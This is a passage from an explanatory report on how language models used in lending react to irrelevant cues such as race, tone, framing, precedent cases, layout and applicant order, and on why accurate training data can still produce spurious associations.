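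*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, compared applications that stated the applicant's race with ones that did not. The label "Hispanic" lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approvals by 1.2 points, and "Black" lowered them by 7.7. Applicants labeled white or Asian did slightly better than those with no label. In separate tests, the model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and showed no significant difference between men and women. Priest found that an older writing style helped a little, but writing style and stated age are different cues, and the tasks differ too.

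US law bars lenders from using race in credit decisions, so a field reading "Race: Black" is a stress test, and names and addresses are more realistic cues. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the label with names that most Americans perceive as Black or white, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 10 basis points. When they instead used cities with large or small Black populations, the interest rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was not significant. These proxies are weaker signals of race, and they may also suggest wealth or local house prices.

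In conference slides with the same title as the 2025 paper, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) examined whether the higher rates could reflect real risk by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations with the outcomes of 1,000 approved loans. When the prompt included each borrower's actual race, the model recommended rates 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and down payments. When the prompt omitted race, the difference was about 5 basis points and not significant. Black borrowers fell behind on payments slightly less often than similar white borrowers, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 11 points less often to 6 points more often. The data therefore don't support charging Black borrowers more, though they can't prove that the risks were equal.

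*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) reports mixed results for subtler cues. Cook and Kazinnik tested five open models, whose weights anyone can download, on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. The prompt stated the applicant's race in one set of tests and named a university in another, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students identify as Black. A short prompt gave only the credit score, while a longer one added income, age, loan amount and the two ratios that mortgage lenders use. The table shows how many more basis points of interest each model charged the applicant marked as Black.

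| Model | Race stated, short prompt | Race stated, long prompt | University, short prompt | University, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 27 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | −13 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 24 | 12 |

For most models, the gaps shrank when the prompt contained more financial information. Research on human lending found a gap of 6.5 basis points after accounting for similar variables. When the prompt stated the applicant's race and included full financial figures, four of the five models showed a larger gap than that.

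The averages again hide many individual changes. With the long prompt and the university cue, Command R's average gap was only 12 basis points, but it quoted a different rate for 51% of the profiles. Cook and Kazinnik ran the models at a setting that always gives identical text the same answer, so randomness cannot explain those differences. But the models might have reacted to a difference between the two universities other than race. Brigham Young's students are almost all members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the cue also changes the applicant's likely religion.

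### Why the racial gaps point in different directions

Models appear to have discriminated against Black applicants in 2024 and in favour of minorities in 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects that models did not mention in their reasoning. Across loans, hiring and university admissions, all the racial effects of this kind favoured the minority group, and all the gender effects favoured women. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained models so firmly against disadvantaging minorities that the models now favour them. They did not test this, which would require comparing models before and after that training.

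Model generation probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of OpenAI's older models, loan applications that stated the applicant's race, and it approved Black applicants 5.0 percentage points more often than white applicants. Bowen and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both approved Black applicants less often. The exact versions may differ, but models of the same generation gave opposite results, so the design of the experiments must also have contributed.

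One difference between the studies is the form of the answer. Bowen and colleagues allowed only a digit and a rate, and Cook and Kazinnik only a number or a yes or no, while Arcuschin and colleagues let the model reason first. Reasoning seems to reduce such effects in hiring, where Arcuschin and colleagues found gaps of 3 to 5 points, compared with 6 to 12 points in earlier research on the same résumés. A model that has to discuss income and debt before deciding may give less weight to a label. It may also identify the label and compensate for it, which could reverse the gap, although none of these studies isolated that step for loans.

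Another reason the effect sizes are not comparable is that Arcuschin and colleagues set aside any cue that a model often cited in its written reasoning. Large effects are more likely to appear there, so their table leaves out some of the strongest effects by design, whereas Bowen and colleagues reported whatever gap they found.

The applications also differed. Bowen and colleagues used real files, 92% of which lenders had approved. The synthetic applications included combinations such as the janitor with an income of $156,564, which can suggest that the applicant is lying. Race may change how a model resolves such contradictions, which would rarely appear in real files. The number of borderline applications also matters. The Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone and showed no clear approval gap but still charged Black applicants more, so a lender that checked only approvals would have missed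 this disparity.

Even the length of the prompt can reverse the result. Command R quoted Black applicants rates 97 basis points lower when the prompt gave only a credit score, but 23 basis points higher when it gave a fuller application. The direction can also depend on which outcome is measured. With the short prompt and credit scores below 600, Mistral was more confident about approving Black applicants but also quoted them higher rates.

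Finally, the rewrites may change more than the cue. Turning a casual letter into a formal one changes many words, some of which can carry information, while replacing "white" with "Black" in a list changes only one. In one pair from Arcuschin and colleagues, an applicant with an income of $197,930 wanted $73,937 for a vacation. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version, which mentioned relaxing and having "some great times", but approved the formal version, which described a much-needed vacation for the applicant's family. The tone might explain the different decisions, but so might the mention of family.

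The researchers used another language model to check for such problems, and this check removed 39 of 191 loan cues. A cue could still pass with extra differences in up to a quarter of its sampled pairs. This is a bigger concern for style than for race or religion, which can be stated in one label or sentence. The findings on tone and English are therefore weaker evidence about style alone, even though they were the largest loan effects reported for the two Gemma models.

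A lender cannot correct for a racial effect by assuming it runs in the same direction as in any of these experiments. Adding points for Black applicants because GPT-4 Turbo marked them down could make matters worse with a model that behaves like Claude Sonnet 4, and it would also be unlawful. Only figures for the lender's own model, prompt and applications apply.

### Three points across 100,000 applications

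Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and its model approves formal letters three percentage points more often than casual ones. If every applicant wrote casually, the lender would approve 3,000 fewer people than if everyone wrote formally. If only a fifth did, which is more realistic, it would approve about 600 fewer.

When a lender approves most applications, a three-point drop in the approval rate can mean a large relative increase in refusals. For example, if it approves 92% of formal letters but only 89% of casual ones, the refusal rate rises from 8% to 11%, an increase of more than a third.

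The number of people affected also exceeds the net figure. With a net effect of three points and a flip rate of 10%, switching all 100,000 letters from formal to casual would turn 6,500 approvals into refusals and 3,500 refusals into approvals. Some of those 10,000 changes would be noise, and the changes would not be spread evenly across applicants. If only 15,000 applications were borderline and tone could not change the decision on the rest, the net loss of 3,000 approvals would fall entirely on the borderline group, a net loss of one approval for every five applications.

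## What other text around an application changes the decision?

An applicant writes only part of what the model reads. The file may also contain an accountant's letter, a house valuation or a loan officer's comments. The lender's software lays out the figures and may add earlier cases for comparison. Applicants rarely see this text, so they can't correct it or adjust their own wording to account for it. Several experiments show that such text can change decisions, but most used tasks other than lending.

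### The prestige of a source and the framing of a fact

The noise floor of about 5% described earlier comes from ICE-Guard, a test that Basu and Chakraborty built from 3,000 short invented cases. The cases cover ten kinds of decision and three kinds of swap. A demographic swap changes details such as a person's name. An authority swap changes the prestige of a source, for example by replacing a Harvard study with a community college study. A framing swap restates the same fact, for example by turning a 95% survival rate into a 5% death rate. In February 2026, Basu and Chakraborty ran a sample of the pairs of original and swapped cases on 11 models. The table gives the flip rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

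| Swap | Loan approval | Investment recommendation | Average of all ten kinds of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.0% (0.0–3.4) | 4.7% (2.0–10.5) | 2.2% |
| Authority | 3.6% (1.4–9.0) | 22.6% (15.7–31.5) | 5.8% |
| Framing | 3.7% (1.4–9.1) | 20.4% (13.9–28.9) | 5.0% |

The two largest figures concern advice to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. Basu and Chakraborty call this category "finance", so a reader could mistake the figures for lending results. In their example, a company has revenue of $285 million, growth of 28% and a "strong buy" rating. A model recommended buying the shares when the rating came from JP Morgan's top analyst, and holding them when it came from a retail investor's blog.

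Each model judged only about ten loan pairs for each kind of swap, so the pooled flip rate of 3.6% represents four flips. The 5% noise floor is probably too high for loans. None of the roughly 110 demographic pairs flipped, and the chance of that would be less than 1% if 5% of loan pairs flipped for no reason. The four flips could therefore be real effects or noise, even though their rate is below 5%. The lack of flips in the demographic pairs doesn't show that models ignore names, because the 1.3-point approval gap that Bowen and colleagues found with names would usually not show up in a sample this small.

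Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing affect models more than demographic details do. Much of their evidence comes from investment advice, which produced about 40% of authority and framing flips. Without it, the averages are 3.9% for authority, 3.3% for framing and 1.9% for demographics. The ranking stays the same, but all three averages are below the researchers' noise floor.

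Investment advice may also have flipped more often because it offered three options, which gives a small change more ways to alter the decision. That can't be the full explanation, since the sentencing cases also had three options and rarely flipped.

More seriously, an analyst's credentials may be legitimate evidence. A professional analyst may have better information than an anonymous blogger, so a model that trusts the analyst more isn't necessarily making a mistake. Similarly, lenders would want a model to trust audited accounts more than figures the owner typed up, but not to prefer a reference because it came from a famous bank. Framing swaps are easier to judge. "Nine of the last ten payments were on time" and "one of the last ten payments was late" describe the same record, so they should lead to the same decision.

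To check whether the flips were noise, Basu and Chakraborty used another program to compare the model's two written explanations. In 80% of the 140 flips, the explanations differed in substance, and they classed these flips as "reasoned". This check doesn't rule out noise, because a model that reaches opposite answers by chance will usually write different reasons for them too.

Invented cases may understate the problem. On cases built from real criminal records, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 14% of authority swaps and 16% of framing swaps. On the invented criminal cases, the averages across the 11 models were 2.8% and 1.8%, respectively. These real-case figures come from one model and only 50 cases for each type of swap, and the researchers made no similar comparison for loans. Models also differed widely. Across all ten kinds of decision, authority swaps changed the decision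 in 2% of pairs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Past cases beside the new one

Lenders can encourage a model to treat similar applicants alike by showing it how earlier applications turned out. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* cites work by Babaei and Giudici, who gave GPT-3.5 a few examples and got lending decisions about as good as those of conventional credit models. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested models on loan data from three countries and found that including past loans in the prompt improved predictions by 4.9% to 59.6% over prompts without examples, with most of the gain coming from the first two examples.

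Examples can help on average and still mislead the model about a particular applicant. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance payments. The model received a written policy, a request and three past cases, and was told to decide by applying the policy to the facts of the request. The researchers kept the policy and the request fixed and changed either the decisions recorded for the past cases or the facts of those cases.

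In one request, a customer asked Steam, an online game store, to refund a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update had since removed the online mode advertised on the store page. Steam's policy, as the researchers paraphrased it, guarantees a refund within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to Steam's discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, approved the refund in one of six tries when it saw no past cases, in none of six when it saw three similar cases marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

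The main experiment used 65 requests under nine such policies. All were borderline for DeepSeek, which had approved each one in some of four trial runs and denied it in others. Each past case copied the request but changed a few details so that the policy called for either approval or denial. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request.

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
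|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points on average. The increase was 32.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the same requests. On a separate set of invented policies, the increase was 53.7 points for DeepSeek and about 31 points each for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

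The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. For Luna, the difference was 21.0 points. A customer who played for three hours may look worse next to three customers who played for less than two.

This shift could be a sensible correction if the stronger cases revealed a real weakness in the request. To test this, Yao and colleagues asked three people to judge 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The shift was 24.6 points on requests the judges would approve and 23.3 points on those they would deny, so it wasn't only moving the model toward the right answer. Both estimates are imprecise. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model focused on details the request lacked or simply raised its standards after seeing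 stronger cases.

DeepSeek approved fewer borderline requests when they appeared beside past cases, even though those cases had been decided correctly. It approved 55.1% of the requests with no past cases, 44.1% when the past cases were approvals, and 28.7% when they were denials.

The effect of the recorded decisions depended heavily on how similar the past cases were to the current application. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching their decisions moved approvals by only 9.0 points, and the confidence interval reached zero. The facts of those cases still moved approvals by 22.3 points. Reasoning at length before answering reduced the effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek from 55.1 to 37.5 points, but it also made the model much stricter when it saw no past cases.

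These results suggest two risks for lenders that retrieve earlier credit files. The first is that the model could repeat an old decision because the new file resembles it, even if that decision was wrong or followed a policy that has since changed. When Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of their stored decisions at random, DeepSeek's answers on borderline requests moved about 18 points toward the errors. The second risk is that an ordinary applicant looks weak beside three excellent ones. A loan officer who reads the retrieved files might expect them to help the applicant, because all three were approved.

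There is no direct evidence from loans for either risk. Two borrowers seldom match as closely as these past cases matched the requests, so old decisions may have less influence on most credit files. A business renewing the same loan each year is an exception, because last year's file is nearly a copy of this year's. The three models also weren't the strongest available in late 2026, and stronger models may follow recorded decisions much less or not at all.

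It is also unclear how many lenders retrieve past decisions. The DBS memo agents draw on internal records, but the published accounts don't specify whether those include earlier credit decisions. *CredWise* (2026), an experimental design for assessing credit risk, retrieves passages of lending policy instead, which would avoid the influence of past decisions.

Sometimes the past decision concerns the same applicant. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), models graded answers from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a score from an earlier round, which the researchers had drawn at random from the scores below the pass mark. The new grades depended on the earlier score, but the prompts with a score also contained an attempt number, which may explain part of the effect. Unlike a random score, a lender's earlier refusal may reflect a problem that still exists. If so, the lender can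 state the problem in the file, and the model should respond to that rather than to the refusal.

### How the software lays out the figures

Even an application with no free text has wording, because the lender's software must turn a table of figures into text for the language model. It might write "age: 32, loan term: 48 months" or "A 32-year-old wants to borrow for 48 months." Both versions contain the same facts, so the choice of format should not affect who gets a loan.

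Azime and colleagues compared several layouts, including lists, full sentences and the code used for web pages. They tested ten open language models on data sets of 614 to 1,451 loans from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

The layout affected the scores, but no layout was best for every model and dataset. Full sentences gave the best result for Meta's Llama 3 70B on the Ghanaian loans. Two models trained for finance did best on the German loans when the data came as a list or as one short sentence per field. On the US loans, Google's Gemma 2 27B led with every layout except full sentences. With the default layout, which gives only field names and values, none of the ten models beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method. These models are at least two years old, and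 current models may handle layouts more consistently.

A model could get the same F1 score with two layouts and still decide many applications differently. Azime and colleagues report scores for each layout, but not how many applicants received a different answer when the layout changed. A paired test would count them, and it would be easy to run because software can produce both versions without changing any facts.

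They also report that some layouts widened the gap between men's and women's approval rates among applicants whose records showed a good outcome. This finding is weak because their baseline, a program that guessed at random and so can't favor either sex, had a gap of 38 percentage points on the German loans and 35 on the US ones. The largest gap for any language model with the default layout was 17 points. Several models had no gap, but many of the models approved or rejected nearly everyone, which makes the gap zero regardless of how they would handle harder choices.

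The lender's instructions can also affect the model's prediction. Azime and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt, all asking the model to predict repayment. The choice of version mattered little for the Ghanaian and US loans but much more for the German ones. A lender therefore can't assume that its test results will still hold after it rewrites the instructions.

In the US data, the loan's identification number appeared to affect most of the decisions when the researchers estimated how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. It should have had no influence, because an ID such as LP002101 has no bearing on whether someone will repay. The researchers considered these estimates inconclusive overall, and they illustrate the US result with only two applications. Still, a lender loses nothing by removing the number before giving the file to the model.

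### Which applicant comes first

Most lenders compare each applicant with a threshold, not with other applicants. But a fund with a fixed budget may have to choose between two borrowers, and a bank might ask a model to rank a batch of files for review. The order of the files could then also affect the model's decision, though it should not.

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between two people in 12 situations where being chosen was desirable. One involved two mortgage applications, and others involved university places, promotions and organ transplants. Across nearly 24,000 choices, the models picked the person listed first 57.2% of the time. Their preference for women in the same experiment was about as large, with women chosen 56.4% of the time. In situations where being chosen was bad, such as layoffs and evictions, the order had little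 or no effect.

The 57.2% is an average across all 12 situations, not a result for mortgages. Rozado calculated it later from choices he had collected to study gender. He showed each pair of documents twice, swapping the gender labels but keeping the documents in the same order. If the stronger document came first more often, that would account for some of the effect. A proper test would swap the order of the documents.

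Document quality is unlikely to explain everything, because other studies have also found order effects. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, most models favored the first of two job candidates. *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making* (Dimino, Sarmah and colleagues, 2025) traced order effects in financial choices between two options to particular parts of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reported that order can lead a model to pick a strictly worse option, and that order usually has a stronger effect than gender.

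The effect of list order depends on the model. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), hotels listed second to fifth were on average recommended only 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points less often than hotels listed first. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points.

Models can differ in which position they favor. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools with similar neutral descriptions. Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in 21%. A lender that switched model suppliers could therefore go from favoring the first applicant in each pair to favoring the second, even if its policy and the applicants' files stayed the same.

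Rozado recommends running each comparison several times in random order and averaging the results. Judging applicants separately avoids the comparison, and he cites earlier hiring research in which models treated men and women more equally when judging them separately. When a lender does compare applicants, order probably affects close calls most. In the software experiment, order mattered most when the descriptions gave the model no good reason to prefer either tool.

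## Why does accurate training data not prevent these errors?

Even if a lender records the outcome of every past loan correctly, a model trained on those records can still learn spurious cues. Correct records can contain coincidences, and a model can learn these as easily as it learns the real causes of default.

### A stock phrase at one branch

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 past loans and a correct record of whether each borrower repaid. In 1,000 of the files, the loan officer's notes include the stock phrase "We are pleased to submit this application." Branch A wrote 800 of these files and 200 of the 9,000 files without the phrase. 20% of Branch A's loans default, perhaps because a large local employer closed, compared with 5% at all other branches. Within each branch, loans with and without the phrase default at the same rate.

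| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 800 loans, 160 defaults | 200 loans, 40 defaults |
| Other branches | 200 loans, 10 defaults | 8,800 loans, 440 defaults |
| All branches | 1,000 loans, 170 defaults (17%) | 9,000 loans, 480 defaults (5.3%) |

A model that reads the notes but doesn't know the branch will learn, correctly for these loans, that applicants whose files contain the phrase are about three times as likely to default. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it will refuse everyone whose file contains the phrase, and the default rate on its loans will fall from 6.5% to 5.3%. But this rule already gets many individuals wrong. It refuses 200 applicants from other branches, 190 of whom would repay, and approves 200 from Branch A whose risk is 20%.

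Now suppose head office adds the phrase to the template that every branch uses. The model predicts a 17% risk for every applicant and refuses all of them, although 93.5% would repay. Nobody became riskier. The only change is in where files with the phrase come from:

P(default | phrase) = P(Branch A | phrase) × 20% + P(other branch | phrase) × 5%

In the old records, the weighted average is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. With the new template, it is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%, which is below the cut-off.

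Lenders usually check a model on loans kept out of its training, but a random sample of the old loans would not reveal this error. Among 2,000 such loans, about 200 would contain the phrase and about 34 of those would default, which is 17% again. The model's ROC-AUC would be about 0.59 on both the training loans and the test loans. Under the new template it would drop to 0.5, no better than guessing, because every applicant would get the same prediction. A larger random sample wouldn't help, since it would contain the same link between the phrase and Branch A.

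Telling the model which branch wrote each file would solve the problem here. The phrase would then add no predictive information, and the ROC-AUC would rise to 0.61. But the lender would have to know that the branch was the missing variable, and real files contain thousands of phrases that could each reflect something different. A branch can also be a proxy for an applicant's neighbourhood, and therefore for race.

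### Many rules fit the same records

A correct label shows that a borrower defaulted, but not why. Suppose every file from Branch A contained a certain phrase and no other files did. "Refuse files with the phrase" and "refuse files from Branch A" would then give the same answer for every past loan. Adding more loans with the same pattern would not separate the two rules, and checking for recording errors would not help because the records are already accurate. Which rule the model learned would depend on details of its training, such as which pattern was easier to pick up.

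*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of modern AI are symptoms of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a rule that works on familiar data but fails when conditions change. It points to related problems in education and animal psychology, and suggests that the tendency may be common to learning systems of all kinds. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related problem, which it calls underspecification. The training data and test scores do not determine which of several rules the model will learn, so a good score does not rule out a shortcut.

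*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026), a study of car loans, uses the term "model risk" for errors that arise when conditions change in ways the training data did not include. Khoei is referring to unexpected shocks, but in the branch example a new letter template is enough to cause such errors.

### Refused applicants leave no outcome

In the branch example, the lender knew how all 10,000 loans turned out. But a real lender sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, so once its model starts refusing applications that contain the phrase, the lender stops collecting the evidence that could correct the model.

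Suppose the phrase spreads gradually, until it appears in half of the files from other branches that used to lack it. Of the next 10,000 applicants, the model refuses 5,400 and approves 4,600. The approved loans default at 5.7%, close to the 5.3% that the model predicted, so the model appears to be working. The refused applicants would have defaulted at 7.2%, well under the cut-off, but the lender never finds that out. It would notice that refusals had risen from 10% to 54% of applications, but it might conclude that its applicants had become riskier, because the model would predict more defaults. To learn otherwise, it would have to lend to some of the people the model rejects.

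Statistical corrections can help a little. Cong and colleagues used an adapted form of the Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each applicant was to get a loan and uses that estimate to adjust the predictions of default. The adjustment depends on assumptions about the refused applicants that are hard to check without knowing whether they would have repaid.

The missing outcomes accumulate more for some groups than for others. MIT Technology Review's *Bias isn't the only problem with credit scores* (2021) describes a study in which the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson examined the credit reports of 50 million US consumers. Scores were less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit histories contained less data. Lowering the approval threshold for the whole group would not fix this, because the errors ran in both directions, and an applicant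 with a score of 620 might should have 615 or 625. People whom lenders wrongly refuse then never build the credit history that would qualify them later.

Language models may also rely more on spurious cues when an applicant has a thin credit history. Cook and Kazinnik's short mortgage prompts mostly produced wider racial gaps, and those prompts resemble the file of an applicant with few figures. However, they did not test thin histories directly.

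Even a correctly recorded default may partly result from an earlier credit score. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used a 14-day cut-off that affects whether an additional credit inquiry counts against a consumer. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with past credit problems. For that group, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling.

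The choice of target also matters. A company that wants accurate forecasts has a reason to limit the defaults its scores cause, but one that only wants to separate defaulters from other borrowers does not, because the extra defaults make its scores look better. Much of the research on loan text uses ROC-AUC, which measures separation.

### What a language model learned before it saw a loan

The model in the branch example learned only from the lender's loans, but a language model already has associations from earlier training. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of general text, which is called pretraining, and then to follow instructions and give useful answers. OLMo 2, a family of open models, learned from about 3 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten thousand loan letters of 200 words each would come to less than 3 million tokens,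 about a millionth as much.

General text contains many associations between how people write and how they live, including some about money. When a lender only describes an applicant in a prompt, it relies on a model that learned all of these associations and wasn't trained on the lender's own accurate records. The experiments on race, tone and English described earlier used models as their developers supplied them, so errors in a lender's records can't explain the results.

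A lender can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the lender's own loans. That can weaken a false association, but only if the records contain enough evidence against it. If none of 10,000 past applicants mentioned a football club, the records provide no direct evidence about how to treat an applicant who does. Rare phrases provide little evidence. If 30 letters contain "God bless" and the overall default rate is 6.5%, the lender would expect about two defaults among them. Four defaults would be about twice the usual rate but could easily occur by chance.

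Experiments are needed to determine how much fine-tuning on loan data removes these associations. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 examined parts of the problem, but none used loan applications.

### Sentence patterns tied to topics

A model can learn the wrong lesson from accurate training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led study, tested whether models link topics to sentence patterns, defined as sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

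The researchers built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. A fact about a country, for example, might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France." After fine-tuning OLMo 2 models of three sizes on these examples, the researchers asked for facts in their usual pattern and in the pattern of another topic. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words, or rewrote the sentence completely. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, with 13 billion parameters.

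| Wording of the prompt | Usual pattern for the topic | Pattern from another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| New sentence structure, same meaning | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by more than half when the wording followed another topic's pattern, even though the model had been trained only on correct facts. Using antonyms to reverse the meaning made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. Larger models did no better. With the training wording, accuracy fell by 51 percentage points for the smallest model, 41 for the middle one and 54 for the largest.

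The design probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers kept the wording neutral to avoid revealing the topic, which left the sentence pattern as one of the few clues to which fact the model should supply. If a prompt uses the pattern for genres to ask what Paris "shares an established relationship with", it isn't obvious that the answer should be France.

The study's best-known example also makes the effect look stronger than it was. Zewe's MIT news article on the work, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that a model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" and that models often answered correctly even when the question was nonsense. In the controlled experiment, random words reduced accuracy on the usual pattern to between 13% and 24%, depending on the model's size.

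Shaib and colleagues then tested models that they had not trained. One task was to classify short messages as positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 69% in familiar patterns to 36% in others, and OLMo 2's fell from 85% to 48%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed no drop. But the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its exact wording. A model would tend to do better on such prompts with synonyms too, so this selection may explain part of the gap. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm those models' training data. They did not test reasoning models.

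Sentence patterns are a plausible source of spurious cues in credit files, where letters often follow templates. They may also help explain why the choice of rewriting model mattered so much in Priest's complaints, since two models can both keep all the facts but tend to use different sentence structures.

### Irrelevant features in correct answers

A different training method might make a model less sensitive to irrelevant features if accurate data isn't enough. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three common methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce correct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses individual answers marked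 as good or bad.

The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, planted irrelevant patterns in the training data. In one set of questions about documents, the preferred answers contained a date unrelated to the question, while the rejected answers contained no date. In one set of arithmetic problems, every correct answer lay between 1 and 5. The researchers could keep the answers both correct and within this range by adding an instruction to a problem, such as dividing the result by 20. The planted pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The researchers trained 162 models, one for each combination of three Llama models, nine data sets, three methods and these two levels.

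More contamination often lowered accuracy, but not always. Accuracy fell most clearly when the preferred answer to document questions was always "no answer". On arithmetic, accuracy changed little under DPO and KTO, and some models trained with supervised fine-tuning improved. DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions, with accuracy of about 40% to 48% compared with 30% to 34%.

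These results don't identify a training method that a lender can rely on for loans. Reading a credit file is more like answering questions about a document than doing arithmetic, which might favour supervised fine-tuning, but an approval decision differs from both. The comparison also lacks a version with no planted pattern, so it can't show how much harm the pattern had already done at the 10% level. The researchers measured accuracy, so a model could have learned to add dates without lowering its score. They tested ordinary training methods, not those designed to remove cues.

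### Patterns that the file does not support

Some errors can occur even when a lender's records contain no misleading pattern, because the model infers a connection from the text it is given. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on each of three tasks. It measured how much more strongly a reader perceives a relationship than the evidence supports.

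In the investment task, participants read 36 statements about two companies and chose one to invest in. Two-thirds of the statements about each company were positive (16 of 24 for the larger company and 8 of 12 for the smaller). In another task, participants read about ambiguous events, such as a surge of emails before a promotion decision, and rated how strongly they were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain.

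| | Chose the smaller company | Average rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 5.1 |
| Average of nine models | 31% | 5.4 |

In a similar task about two groups of animals, the models chose a teammate from the less-described group 15% of the time, while people did so 46% of the time.

Choosing the larger company when the proportions match is not clearly a mistake, although Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the correct result. Someone who initially considers every success rate equally likely would estimate a rate of 65.4% for the larger company, (16 + 1)/(24 + 2), and 64.3% for the smaller, (8 + 1)/(12 + 2). The difference is tiny, but it can produce a consistent preference in a forced choice.

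A control experiment is harder to explain this way. The larger company had 14 positive and 8 negative statements, a slightly worse record than the smaller company's, yet GPT-4o chose the smaller company only 35% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 41%. When the two companies had equally good records and the same number of statements, both models chose the one that had been smaller 43% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. The amount of text therefore seems to have influenced their choices. In lending, an old business usually produces more paperwork than a new one, so a similar effect could put new businesses at a disadvantage.

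The ratings of ambiguous events provide stronger evidence of a mistake. GPT-5.2's average rating was 6.2 without proof of a connection and only slightly higher, 7.0, with direct proof. Evidence against a connection did lower the ratings of all four models in this control, to about 2.6. The problem appears when the facts merely suggest a link. Credit files contain many coincidences of this kind, such as a large deposit shortly before an application or a change of job soon after a move. A model that interprets one as a sign of fraud or financial trouble could refuse an applicant because of a connection it did not learn from any past loan.

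Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between the models and people but did not close it. Suppressing certain internal signals in open models also reduced the effect of irrelevant wording.

### When different lenders refuse the same people

A wrongful refusal does less harm if another lender will approve the applicant. Suppose five lenders each refuse 10% of the people who would repay. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only 1 in 100,000 of these people. If they make exactly the same errors, all five will refuse 1 in 10, although each lender's accuracy is unchanged.

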